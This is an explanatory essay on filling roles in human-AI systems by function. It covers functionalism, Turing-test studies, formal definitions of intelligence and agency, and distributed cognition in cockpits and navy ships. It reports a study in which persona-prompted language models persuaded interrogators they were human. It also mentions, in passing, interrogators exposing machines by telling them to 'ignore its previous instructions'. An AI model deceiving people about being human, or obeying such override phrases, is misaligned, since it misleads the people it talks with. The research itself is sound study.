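# Assigning roles by function rather than by kind in human-AI systems

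## What it means to assign a role by function

Assigning roles by function means filling each position in a shared activity according to what the position requires, regardless of whether a person, a machine or a group meets the requirement. The idea draws on philosophy of mind, cognitive science and the engineering of human-machine teams. It became a practical question once AI systems began to do work that employers had given only to people, such as approving loans or telling staff what to do next. Most of the disagreement concerns positions that carry authority, and the stronger suggestion that a person and a machine could trade positions without making the result worse.

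A joint system is two or more people or machines whose coupled activity produces a result that people assess as a whole. A role is a position in a joint system, defined by what its holder must do and how the holder must interact with the other positions. The occupant is the person, machine or group that fills the role at a given time. People often use the same word for a role and its occupant. For example, "the judge" refers to the occupant in "The judge has a cold", but to the role in "The judge rules on objections", which stays true if the court gets a new judge tomorrow.

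### The courtroom and its slots

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) also use the courtroom as their example in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. The essay, by three members of Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, appeared in *Science* in March 2026. They write that a court functions because "judge," "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined slots, "independent of who occupies them". They want institutions for AI agents to work the same way, so that an agent's identity "matters less than its ability to fulfill a role protocol". A role protocol here is roughly the rules for what the holder of a role does and how it deals with the others.

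The courtroom comes late in the essay, as a practical application of a broader thesis about intelligence. Evans and colleagues argue that intelligence has many dimensions and arises between parties, and that even "human-scale" intelligence is a property of groups. They reject the idea of a single enormous artificial mind that improves itself until it surpasses humanity. They see earlier leaps in intelligence as social too: primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy built social intelligence into lasting institutions. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy, and say the system was functionally more intelligent than he was.

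Their evidence from AI is a study that two of the three co-wrote on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which are reasoning models, or language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers found something like a conversation in those steps, with distinct perspectives that question, check and reconcile with one another. They primed and amplified this pattern, and concluded that it accounts for the models' advantage on hard reasoning tasks. The pattern also grew when training rewarded a base model for accuracy alone. However, both models date from early 2025, and a dialogue inside one model's text is quite different from a court or a firm. The study supports the claim that reasoning gains from an interplay of perspectives, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that one can design human-AI institutions as sets of slots.

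Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. The dominant method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can scale to billions of agents. They propose replacing it with "institutional alignment", which relies largely on roles and norms to guide behaviour, as courts, markets and bureaucracies do. Humans remain involved throughout, working alongside AI agents in varying arrangements, and the two check each other. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm.

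Evans and colleagues write that identity "matters less", which leaves room for it to matter, so the essay does not claim that people and machines can replace one another freely. They do not formally define a slot or compare how well a court works with different occupants. They also insist that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself, which limits who may fill a role, since an auditor has to be someone other than the party under audit.

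### The philosophical root

People separated roles from whatever fills them long before AI agents existed. Block's *What is functionalism* gives the example of a carburetor, which is anything that mixes fuel and air in an internal combustion engine. Functionalism applies the same idea to the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines it as the doctrine that a state counts as a thought, a desire or a pain because of the role it plays in its system, whatever its internal constitution. In the encyclopedia's simplified example, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, and wincing. A certain kind of neural activity may play this role in humans, and something in silicon might play it in a hypothetical android, a possibility philosophers call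 multiple realizability.

In 1967, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam made the classic argument for defining mental states by function. His opponents held that every psychological state is identical to some physical-chemical state of the brain. In *The nature of mental states*, Putnam (1975) points out that they must then find a single physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all share when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could have. They must do the same for every other psychological state. One counterexample, such as hunger with different physical correlates in the octopus and the mammal, would refute the theory, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that one exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reduces the argument to two premises: distinct physical kinds can realise at least some mental kinds,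 and a mental kind that distinct physical kinds can realise is not identical to any one of them. It follows that some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

Only functionalism's form of description carries over to roles in joint systems. It defines a position by its relations and leaves open what fills it. It implies nothing about how well a given occupant does the job. Mousetraps, another stock example of a functional kind, come in many designs, and some designs catch more mice than others. Functionalism itself is a theory of mental states, so a person who doubts that silicon could ever feel pain may still hold that a machine could do a court clerk's work. Putnam also did not think that any group with the right parts forms one mind, and he added a condition to his hypothesis to stop a swarm of bees from counting as a single feeler of pain.

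### Three claims of rising strength

People who say that roles matter more than identities may mean any of three things, which some notation helps distinguish. Let *a* be an assignment, which maps each role in the system to an occupant. Let V(*a*) be how well the joint system performs under that assignment, on the measure its assessors have chosen. Let q(*x*, *r*) be how well occupant *x* performs role *r*.

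- Kind-neutral description: one can describe the system by its roles without saying what sort of entity fills them. The list of roles and requirements makes sense before anyone has picked an *a*.
- Open eligibility: anything that meets a role's requirements may fill it, whatever kind of entity it is. Each role *r* has a threshold t(*r*), and *x* may hold the role whenever q(*x*, *r*) ≥ t(*r*).
- Interchangeability: two occupants can exchange roles without changing how well the system performs. If *a*′ is the assignment that results when *x* and *y* trade places and everyone else stays put, then V(*a*′) = V(*a*).

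Interchangeability is the strongest claim only if both occupants are eligible for both roles. Otherwise, a swap could put an incompetent occupant in a role and still pass the test because a gain elsewhere kept the total the same.

A juror's task is to attend to the evidence, deliberate and vote. This description doesn't mention human beings, even though the role isn't open to every kind of candidate. In October 2025, UNC School of Law had ChatGPT, Claude and Grok serve as jurors in a mock trial. A law professor had based the fictional robbery case on a real juvenile case in North Carolina. The three systems voted unanimously to acquit, whereas the judge in the real case had convicted. One mock trial can't settle which verdict was better, but it shows that people can describe the jury's role in terms that machines can attempt.

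Whether a machine may sit on a real jury is a separate question, even leaving aside the legal limits on who may serve. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) expect the argument that human experts are more accurate to weaken as technology improves, so they look for one that would still hold. They argue that in a democracy, people who make such decisions should also be liable to be affected by them, so that the participants could, in some meaningful sense, have been in each other's places. A language model could not have been the defendant, as a human juror could, however well it weighs evidence. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept robot jurors only if the legal system also had robot defendants.

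A defender of open eligibility can reply that "could stand where the defendant stands" does not mention species, so it can be added to the juror's requirements without giving up the principle, although no present machine would qualify. The disagreement is then about what may count as a requirement. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson reject open eligibility for juries if only ability counts, as in the threshold above, but they can accept it if relations to the other occupants count too. The rule that an auditor must differ from the audited party is also relational, so it cannot be checked by testing one candidate in isolation. The threshold on q is therefore best read as the simplest version of open eligibility, and some roles probably need more. Public acceptance is a separate matter. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) treats the legitimacy of an AI system as a question of whether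 people regard it as an appropriate actor for a particular social role, and they might not regard it that way even if they know it is competent.

Open eligibility can hold while interchangeability fails, even when everyone involved is human. Suppose a judge and a defence attorney, both experienced lawyers, are each scored out of 10 in both roles. The judge would score 9 as a judge and 6 as an advocate, and the attorney would score 8 as an advocate and 7 as a judge. If the threshold for either role is 5, each may hold either role. But if V is simply the sum of their scores in the roles they hold, the present arrangement gives 17 and the swapped one gives 13.

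For a machine, the nearest evidence comes from replacing the occupant of one seat rather than swapping the occupants of two. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, an experiment that other researchers had earlier run on 31 US federal judges. The task was a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, and the experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas sympathy rather than precedent had influenced the human judges. The occupants therefore behaved differently in the same seat with the same material, but whether V also differed is harder to say until assessors agree on a measure of performance. Someone who wants judges to apply the law as it stands will score the model higher, while someone who thinks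 mercy belongs in judging will score it lower.

### Intention-setting and execution

A court's measure of success comes from outside it, from the law and the public it serves. In many other joint systems, one of the roles supplies the measure. A client who hires a builder decides that there will be a new kitchen, that it must cost less than a certain sum and be ready by June, and that it must fit a table for six. This is intention-setting, which means choosing the goal, its limits and what counts as success. The builder works out which wall to open first, which plumber to call and how to run the pipes. This is execution, which means choosing and performing the actions that pursue a goal already set. Execution involves plenty of judgement, since a builder who did only what the client spelled out would never finish.

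Client and builder are a harder test of role by function than judge and attorney, mainly because trading places can change the measure behind V, which doesn't happen with judge and attorney. Suppose the builder decides what the kitchen should be and the client fits it. Predictably, the tiles will be crooked. But the builder may also have chosen a different kitchen, with no room for the table, and whether that counts as a loss depends on whose wishes set the standard. The project may be a success by the builder's new goal, but the client, who has to eat there, will probably disagree. Writing V(*a*′) = V(*a*) therefore requires a measure that stays the same when the occupants trade roles, such as the client's original wishes or an outside assessor's verdict.

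Ability also may not be what qualifies someone to set intentions. The builder has seen two hundred kitchens and may well know better than the client what would suit the house, but the client still decides because it is the client's house and money. Skill largely determines who should lay the pipes, but it matters much less in determining who should decide what they are for.

Accounts of AI systems disagree on the same point. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that human designers must intervene at three levels that they cannot delegate to the system. The most basic level is the system's structure: how many modules it has, what functional role each plays, and where the boundaries between them are. On this view, part of intention-setting stays with people however capable the machine becomes, so eligibility for that part is not open.

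Workplaces already have machines that give direction. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) sorts workplace AI by its position in the chain of decisions. In healthcare, the systems assisted clinicians, who routinely evaluated and overrode their output. In finance, they approved or denied loan applications, and workers had to explain the result to customers. In management, the institution expected people to follow the system's recommendations and to justify any departure from them. Software in that last position chooses what a worker does next. To the worker this looks much like intention-setting, but to the firm it is execution, since the firm chose the aims that the software pursues. The same occupant can set intentions for the people below it and execute those of the people above, as a builder does when he directs a plumber on a client's project.

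## Definitions of intelligence and agency that look only at interaction

Assigning a role by function requires judging a performance without relying on what the performer is. Several definitions of intelligence and agency would allow this because they refer only to interactions between a system and its surroundings. They leave out different things about the system, which affects how far each definition can be relied on.

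### The witness in Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, set aside the question "Can machines think?" because he feared that an answer based on the ordinary use of the words would amount to an opinion poll. He replaced it with a parlour game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who questions both in typed messages and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. The test therefore compares two occupants of the same role by the interrogator's error rate. The typed messages hide the occupant's voice, body and anything else that doesn't show up in text.

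In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the now-standard version of the test, in which the interrogator looks for the human rather than the woman. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid workers from the online platform Prolific. In each round, an interrogator chatted on a split screen with one human and one machine witness for up to five minutes, then named the one who seemed human. They analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each. The machines were three language models from 2024 and early 2025, plus ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check whether interrogators could spot a weak imitation. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who types short, dry messages.

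| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The percentages show how often the interrogator took the machine for the human. ELIZA lost clearly in both groups, so the interrogators were not just guessing. GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more than half its games in both groups. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. GPT-4.5 could do this in a five-minute chat with a stranger. It was not strictly interchangeable with a person, though, because it was judged human more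 often than the even split expected on average between two human witnesses. The same model did half as well without the persona, which suggests that the model and its instructions filled the role together.

A later test in Finnish, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), had a similar outcome, although the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, which met the researchers' preregistered criterion for a pass. If a right verdict counts as 1, a wrong one as −1 and an undecided one as 0, the mean is 0.03, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.36. But the judges may well have had a moderate ability to spot the machine, which 36 games were too few to detect.

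It is less clear that the witness's role calls for intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of Jones and Bergen's games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the better reasons for judging a witness human was that the witness did not know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game directly tests humanlikeness. Turing's game therefore defines the witness's role without regard to what the witness is made of, but still judges success by resemblance to a human.

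### Performance across all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that needed no human judge. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe a person who failed a Turing test because a judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. They condensed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

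They formalise this as an exchange of signals in turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The history is everything the two have sent so far. An agent, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each next action for any history. An environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward for any history. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best agent always guesses one, since that is right half the time, while zero and two are each right a quarter of the time.

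The universal intelligence of an agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × R(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. "Computable" means that a program could calculate the environment's probabilities, so chance events are allowed.
- R(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
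- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one with K = 3 and a complex one with K = 10, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist with an expected reward of 0.1 in the simple environment and 0.9 in the complex one scores about 0.013. An agent with those rewards reversed scores about 0.113. Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, for roughly this reason. It could only play chess, which contributes little to the sum.

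The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter want their measure to give higher scores to agents that make the simpler guess.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. No program can compute K exactly, which makes it hard to build a usable test, as Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Someone also has to choose the reference computer, and that choice can change which of two agents ranks higher.

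Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence doesn't depend on what the agent is. The agent, π, can be an algorithm, a function that no computer could calculate, or a person pressing keys. They write that their framework "only describes" the roles of agent and environment. They also exclude efficiency from the definition, so two agents that act alike score the same even if one needs a warehouse of computers and the other fits in a skull.

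### Which side is the agent?

The agent and the environment are the same sort of mathematical object here, a map from histories to probabilities over what to send next. The remaining difference in Legg and Hutter's version is that the environment also sends the rewards, which they admit is partly a convenience. They write that a more accurate model would have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that turns the state of the environment into rewards.

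Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, leave rewards out of their definitions, which makes agent and environment fully symmetric. Given a set of actions and a set of observations, an agent maps histories that end in an observation to a probability distribution over actions, and an environment maps histories that end in an action to a distribution over observations. Swapping the names of the two sets turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. For example, a thermostat receives temperatures and sends "on" and "off", but one can also describe the room as a system that receives "on" and "off" and sends temperatures.

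Abel and colleagues then measure how much each side influences the other. Their basic tool is directed information. For two sequences X and Y it is

I(X → Y) = Σ I(X₁…Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁), summed over the steps i.

Directed information from X to Y adds up, over each step, how much the X signals so far reduce uncertainty about the next Y signal, beyond what the earlier Y signals reveal. An agent's empowerment is the most directed information that can flow from its actions to its observations. Its plasticity measures the flow from its observations to its actions. A thermostat stuck on "on" has zero plasticity, because no temperature reading can change the signal it sends.

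Their main result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. They also extend a conservation law, under which the two flows add up to all the information the sequences share, and show that an agent's plasticity and empowerment can be in tension. They speculate that an input-output system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero.

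By that criterion, if the thermostat is an agent, so is the room. The thermostat's plasticity is above zero, so the room's empowerment is too, and the thermostat's empowerment is above zero, so the room's plasticity is too. Influence in both directions can show that the two interact, but not which one is the agent.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that measurement alone cannot identify agency. They adapt four conditions for agency from the philosophers Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and argue that applying each one requires a choice by the observer.

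- An agent has a boundary. Niels Bohr's example was a person with a stick, who may count as a person holding an object or as a longer person, depending on the activity.
- An agent is the source of its own actions. Whether a causal analysis finds such a source depends on which variables the analyst puts in the model.
- An agent has a goal. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° could have the goal of keeping it at 20°. Some principle has to rule out the goals that mean nothing.
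- An agent adapts. A fixed rule that sends different outputs for different inputs counts as adaptive if any change in output will do, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues call a set of these four choices a reference frame, and conclude that agency exists only relative to one. They argue for this philosophically and don't offer a formal proof. They leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention a candidate from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett.

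Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. Someone taking the physical stance works from the system's physical make-up, and someone taking the design stance assumes that it will work as designed. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act accordingly. A person playing against a chess program cannot practically predict its moves from its circuits, but can predict many of them by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts really does have beliefs and desires, since having them requires nothing more. As a rule for choosing frames, this would mean calling something an agent when doing so helps to explain or predict its behaviour. The stance deliberately leaves out the mechanism,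 because its purpose is to make prediction possible without one.

### Finding another agent by touch

Dennett's predictor observes the system from outside, but in most joint systems the parties have to recognise one another from within. One experiment shows how little they may need to know about each other. In *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009) blindfolded pairs of people and gave each person a computer mouse that moved a marker along a shared line whose ends were joined. Participants felt a tap on the finger when their marker met an object, and the tap was the same for every object.

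Each participant could meet the partner's marker, a fixed object, or a lure that followed the partner's marker at a constant distance. The lure moved exactly as the partner did, but the partner felt nothing when the participant touched it. Participants had to click when they thought they had met the other person.

| | Share of contacts | Share of clicks | Clicks relative to contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
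| Partner's marker | 52% | 66% | 1.26 |
| Lure that followed the partner | 15% | 23% | 1.51 |
| Fixed object | 33% | 11% | 0.33 |

Most clicks were correct, even though participants were no more likely to click after touching the partner than after touching the lure. They apparently could not tell the two apart from a single contact, and succeeded because they met the partner far more often. When two searching people touch, both feel it and turn back, so they keep meeting. If one person touches the lure instead, only that person turns back, while the partner moves on and takes the lure along. The pair solved the task through their joint movements, without either participant knowing the answer alone.

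This is strong evidence that detecting another agent can depend on how the two respond to each other rather than on the other's appearance or pattern of motion. It is much weaker evidence about what an agent is, because both participants were human and knew that another person was there, and a short program that turned back after every touch would presumably attract clicks too. Mutual responsiveness seems enough for something to be treated as an agent in that setting, but nearly all roles require more.

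### Several voices in one model

Interaction can also take place inside what looks like one system. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, the study that Evans and colleagues cite, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science and logic to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They compared the models' intermediate steps with those of ordinary models from the same families. They used another language model to count signs of conversation, such as a question followed by an answer, a change of viewpoint, or a clash of views. Compared with text of similar length from its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-R1's text was about 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers and 21 points more likely to contain a change of viewpoint.

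To find out whether this helps, Kim and colleagues studied a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found an internal feature, a direction in the model's activity, that is active at expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversational text. When they strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as combining 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. The model also changed viewpoint and checked earlier steps more often. When they pushed the feature the other way, accuracy fell to 23.8%. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational features gave accuracy only about 4 percentage points higher than strengthening random non-conversational ones, so much of the gain may come from that one feature rather than from conversation in general.

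Their training experiments support the same conclusion. A model rewarded only for correct answers in the right format went from solving almost no puzzles to solving about 58%, and its text became more conversational. In a further test, they first trained models on either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems. One model reached about 40% accuracy after the dialogues and 18% after the monologues. Another reached 38% and 28% early on, although a version with no such preparation eventually caught up with the dialogue-trained one. The models had 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the tasks were arithmetic puzzles and spotting false headlines.

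A language model also identified the "voices" in the reasoning. Kim and colleagues tested it on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, and it attributed 82% of the text correctly when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. Those debates all had several speakers, so the test can't establish that the voices in a model's reasoning are more than changes of tone. Kim and colleagues deliberately take no side on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

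Roles such as proposer and critic can improve a result even when one model fills them all, so a role doesn't need its own occupant. The experiments never put a person or a different model in any of these roles, so they don't show whether occupants are interchangeable.

### From interaction to the irrelevance of kind

People who infer from such definitions that the kind of entity doesn't matter are relying on an argument that goes roughly as follows.

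1. Whether a system is intelligent, or an agent, depends only on how it interacts with its surroundings.
2. Entities of different kinds can interact with their surroundings in the same way.
3. So an entity's kind is irrelevant to whether it is intelligent or an agent.
4. So an entity's kind is irrelevant to whether it can fill a role.

Step 4 follows only if the role requires nothing but intelligence or agency. A juror, for example, may also need to be someone who could have been the defendant. The argument can therefore establish at most that an entity's kind is irrelevant to its ability.

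The second premise is hard to deny as a claim about what is possible, but whether it holds for actual people and machines depends on the range of interactions considered. GPT-4.5 matched people at small talk, but Jones and Bergen's interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Two occupants of a role may respond alike to everything it normally involves and differently to everything else. That is fine for a receptionist, but less so for a role that involves handling emergencies.

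Most of the disagreement is about the first premise. Ned Block, the philosopher who gave the carburetor example, attacked it in 1981 in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He described a machine whose programmers have written down every sensible conversation that fits within the time limit of a Turing test. The machine receives the interrogator's opening message, finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one and sends the next line. After the interrogator replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It would pass the test as well as a person would. But it only looks things up, and Block thought that any intelligence it showed was its programmers'. If he is right, two systems can interact identically while only one of them is intelligent.

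A common reply is that nobody could build Block's machine, since with eight messages and a thousand sensible options for each, its list would already hold 10²⁴ conversations. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection if the premise is meant to define intelligence, because a definition has to handle possible cases as well as buildable ones. David Dowe instead proposed adding a requirement to the test that the machine have a compressed representation of its subject, which Block's machine lacks. But this requirement concedes Block's point, because compression is a fact about the inside of the machine.

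Legg and Hutter accept that their measure of intelligence could not distinguish a complete look-up table from a system that thinks. They define an agent as a map from histories to actions, and such a table is one way of writing down that map. They don't care about the difference, because they want a machine that succeeds across a vast range of environments, however absurd its workings. They say the same about John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. Understanding is of practical concern to them only if it affects performance somewhere, in which case their measure will register the difference.

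This position is consistent, and it has a lot of appeal for someone filling a role. But it relies on the agent's performance in all environments, which nobody can observe, since real tests cover only a sample. Legg and Hutter themselves point out that a collection of programs written for common IQ questions might get a respectable score and be nearly useless for anything else. A person with the same score would probably be good at other things too, because the score would come from abilities that carry over. So even an employer who cares only about results has a reason to examine how a candidate works internally, because this gives evidence of how the candidate will perform in situations the test left out.

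Frame-dependence threatens the first premise in the opposite way, by making agency too easy to attribute. If an observer may choose the boundary and the goal freely, even the rock counts as an agent, and requiring the holder of a role to be an agent excludes nothing. Dennett's answer was that the intentional stance is justified only when it helps us predict behavior. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that it is in the right place predicts nothing we didn't already know. The thermostat is a less clear case, since "it wants the room at 20°" does predict what it will do, although anyone who knows how it works can predict this without the phrase.

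A joint system also restricts the choice of frame, because the people who set up a role have usually fixed much of it. Court rules, for example, settle what evidence reaches a juror, what counts as a verdict and what the verdict is for. It is harder to settle the boundary of the system that fills the role. When software turns down a loan and a clerk explains the refusal to the customer, the lender's role could belong to the software, to the software and the clerk together, or to the bank. The signals that reach the customer don't determine which, and the answer affects whom the customer can complain to.

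Other accounts start by requiring more than the right interaction. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, define an agent as a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of agency. They list seven capacities: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning and monitoring oneself, learning, and doing all this fairly independently. A sponge larva that swims towards light and picks a spot on a reef has some of these to a low degree, and so does a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room. A grain of sand in a current has none, even if it traces the same path as the larva, so someone who recorded only their movements could not tell which was the agent.

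*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) similarly notes that, in debates about free will, how anything can be up to an agent seems to depend largely on the inner processes behind the behaviour, and that these processes may differ between types of agent.

None of this is a reason to exclude machines. Chai and Railton call the capacities they describe a "functional kind", and they include both the larva and the vacuum cleaner in it. They add that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent. Block's objection likewise applies to a lookup table, whether a computer stores it or a person has memorised it, but not to a machine that works out its answers. Functionalism also takes into account the relations between a system's internal states, so a functionalist never had to accept the first premise.

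The argument therefore still holds in a revised form. Whether something is an agent depends on its internal organisation as well as on how it interacts, and since different materials can have the same organisation, its kind is still irrelevant to its ability. Agency is harder to check under the revised premise, because a conversation through a screen is no longer enough. An assessor also needs evidence of how a candidate produces its answers, and that evidence is incomplete for current AI systems. Agency on this account also varies in degree and in which abilities are strong or weak, which matters for joint action with partners of limited agency. A system that plans well but learns badly, for example, could suit one position in a team and not another.

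## How distributed cognition treats people and artifacts

Distributed cognition treats remembering, calculating and similar work as something people and their tools do together. Its core is the studies of ships and aircraft that Edwin Hutchins, an American cognitive scientist and pilot, carried out in the 1980s and 1990s. Hutchins made use of the fact that observers can see how a group of people with instruments produces its answers more easily than how a brain or a neural network does, because people talk, point and write things down.

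Cognitive psychologists usually explain what a person does by asking how the mind represents information and how it transforms and combines those representations. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), Hutchins asks the same questions about an airliner's cockpit, including both pilots and their instruments. He calls this a change in the unit of analysis, from the person to the working system, and argues that the system can have cognitive properties that do not reduce to those of its members.

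### Remembering the landing speeds

Engineers shape an airliner's wings for fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew must enlarge the wings in stages by extending slats at the front and flaps at the back. Each stage has a minimum safe speed. The aircraft may stall if it flies well below that speed, meaning the wings abruptly stop producing enough lift. The crew can't extend everything early, because high speeds strain the flaps. The right speeds also depend on the aircraft's weight, so the crew has to work them out for every landing.

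Hutchins describes how crews do this on the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet. He gives a stylised version of the procedure in an airline's manual and draws on more than 100 flights on which he observed crews. One pilot flies the aircraft. The other, the "pilot not flying", talks to air traffic control, runs the checklists and operates the aircraft's systems.

1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the workload is light, the pilot not flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display. In Hutchins's example it is 121,600 pounds. The pilot then opens a booklet of speed cards at the page for 122,000 pounds, which lists a speed for each position of the slats and flaps.
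2. The pilot not flying puts the card where both can see it and reads out the speeds. The pilot flying repeats them.
3. Both pilots slide small markers called speed bugs around the edge of their airspeed dials. One goes at 227 knots, the minimum speed before any slats or flaps are out. The next two go at 177 and 152 knots, the minimums for two later stages, and the last goes at the landing speed of 128.
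4. As the aircraft slows, the needle approaches the first bug. The pilot flying calls "Flaps 0", and the other pilot checks the speed and moves a lever to the matching label, which extends the slats.
5. On the final approach, an orange marker called the salmon bug shows the target speed. The pilot not flying calls out any difference of more than five knots, so the pilot flying can look elsewhere.

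The same speeds therefore exist in several forms that last for different lengths of time. The booklet holds the speeds for every weight and stays valid for the life of the aircraft. The open page holds one set of speeds and shows which weight the crew chose. Spoken numbers last only a moment, but a pilot whose eyes are busy can still hear them. The bugs keep the numbers for one approach, and interruptions hardly affect them. Both pilots probably remember some of the speeds too, though Hutchins could not tell how well or for how long.

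With bugs, a pilot only has to see whether the needle is near a marker, rather than recall a number, find it on the dial and compare it with the needle. The base of the salmon bug is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points at any part of it, the speed is within five knots of the target. Pilots use the base as a ruler, although the engineer who specified the equivalent instrument for two Boeing jets told Hutchins that the specifications never set its width.

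Hutchins therefore objects to calling the bugs a memory aid, because they give the pilots a different and easier task rather than improving their memories. His argument that the cockpit remembers is roughly as follows.

1. A system remembers something if it creates a record inside itself, keeps it, and uses it to organise what it does later.
2. In the cockpit, the card, the spoken numbers, the bugs and the pilots do this together, and much of it happens outside the pilots' heads.
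3. So the cockpit remembers its speeds.

Most of the argument rests on the first step, which defines memory by its function. Someone who thinks remembering also requires a mind will say that the pilots remember, with the help of records. Hutchins doesn't claim that the cockpit is conscious, so this disagreement is partly about what "memory" means. But treating the whole cockpit as the unit of analysis helps explain some failures. If a pilot opens the booklet at the wrong page, both pilots can set their bugs perfectly and still have the wrong speeds. Testing either pilot's memory wouldn't reveal the mistake, but comparing the card with the weight display a few inches above it would.

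The bugs are weaker evidence that a person and an artifact could trade places. The crew reorganised the work so that nobody needed to recall numbers and compare them with the needle; no bug took over that job. Automation researchers later used the term "substitution myth" for the assumption that a machine can take over a task without changing the rest of the work.

### Roles that outlast their occupants

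Hutchins's book *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) describes navigation on the USS Palau, a US Navy helicopter ship, in San Diego harbour. Bazerman summarises the procedure in Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996). Near land, a team of up to ten people works out the ship's position, usually every three minutes. Two observers, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks through a telescopic device and read their compass bearings. They report the bearings by intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. A plotter draws a line on the chart for each bearing, and the ship should be inside the small triangle where the three lines cross. Another sailor measures the depth of the water at the same time, and no one is aware of everything going on.

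Seifert and Hutchins report in *Learning from Error* that one person usually fixes the ship's position alone, and that a team takes over when the work may exceed what one person can manage. One sailor can therefore fill several roles at once. The navy also replaces individual team members often, so the roles outlast the people in them.

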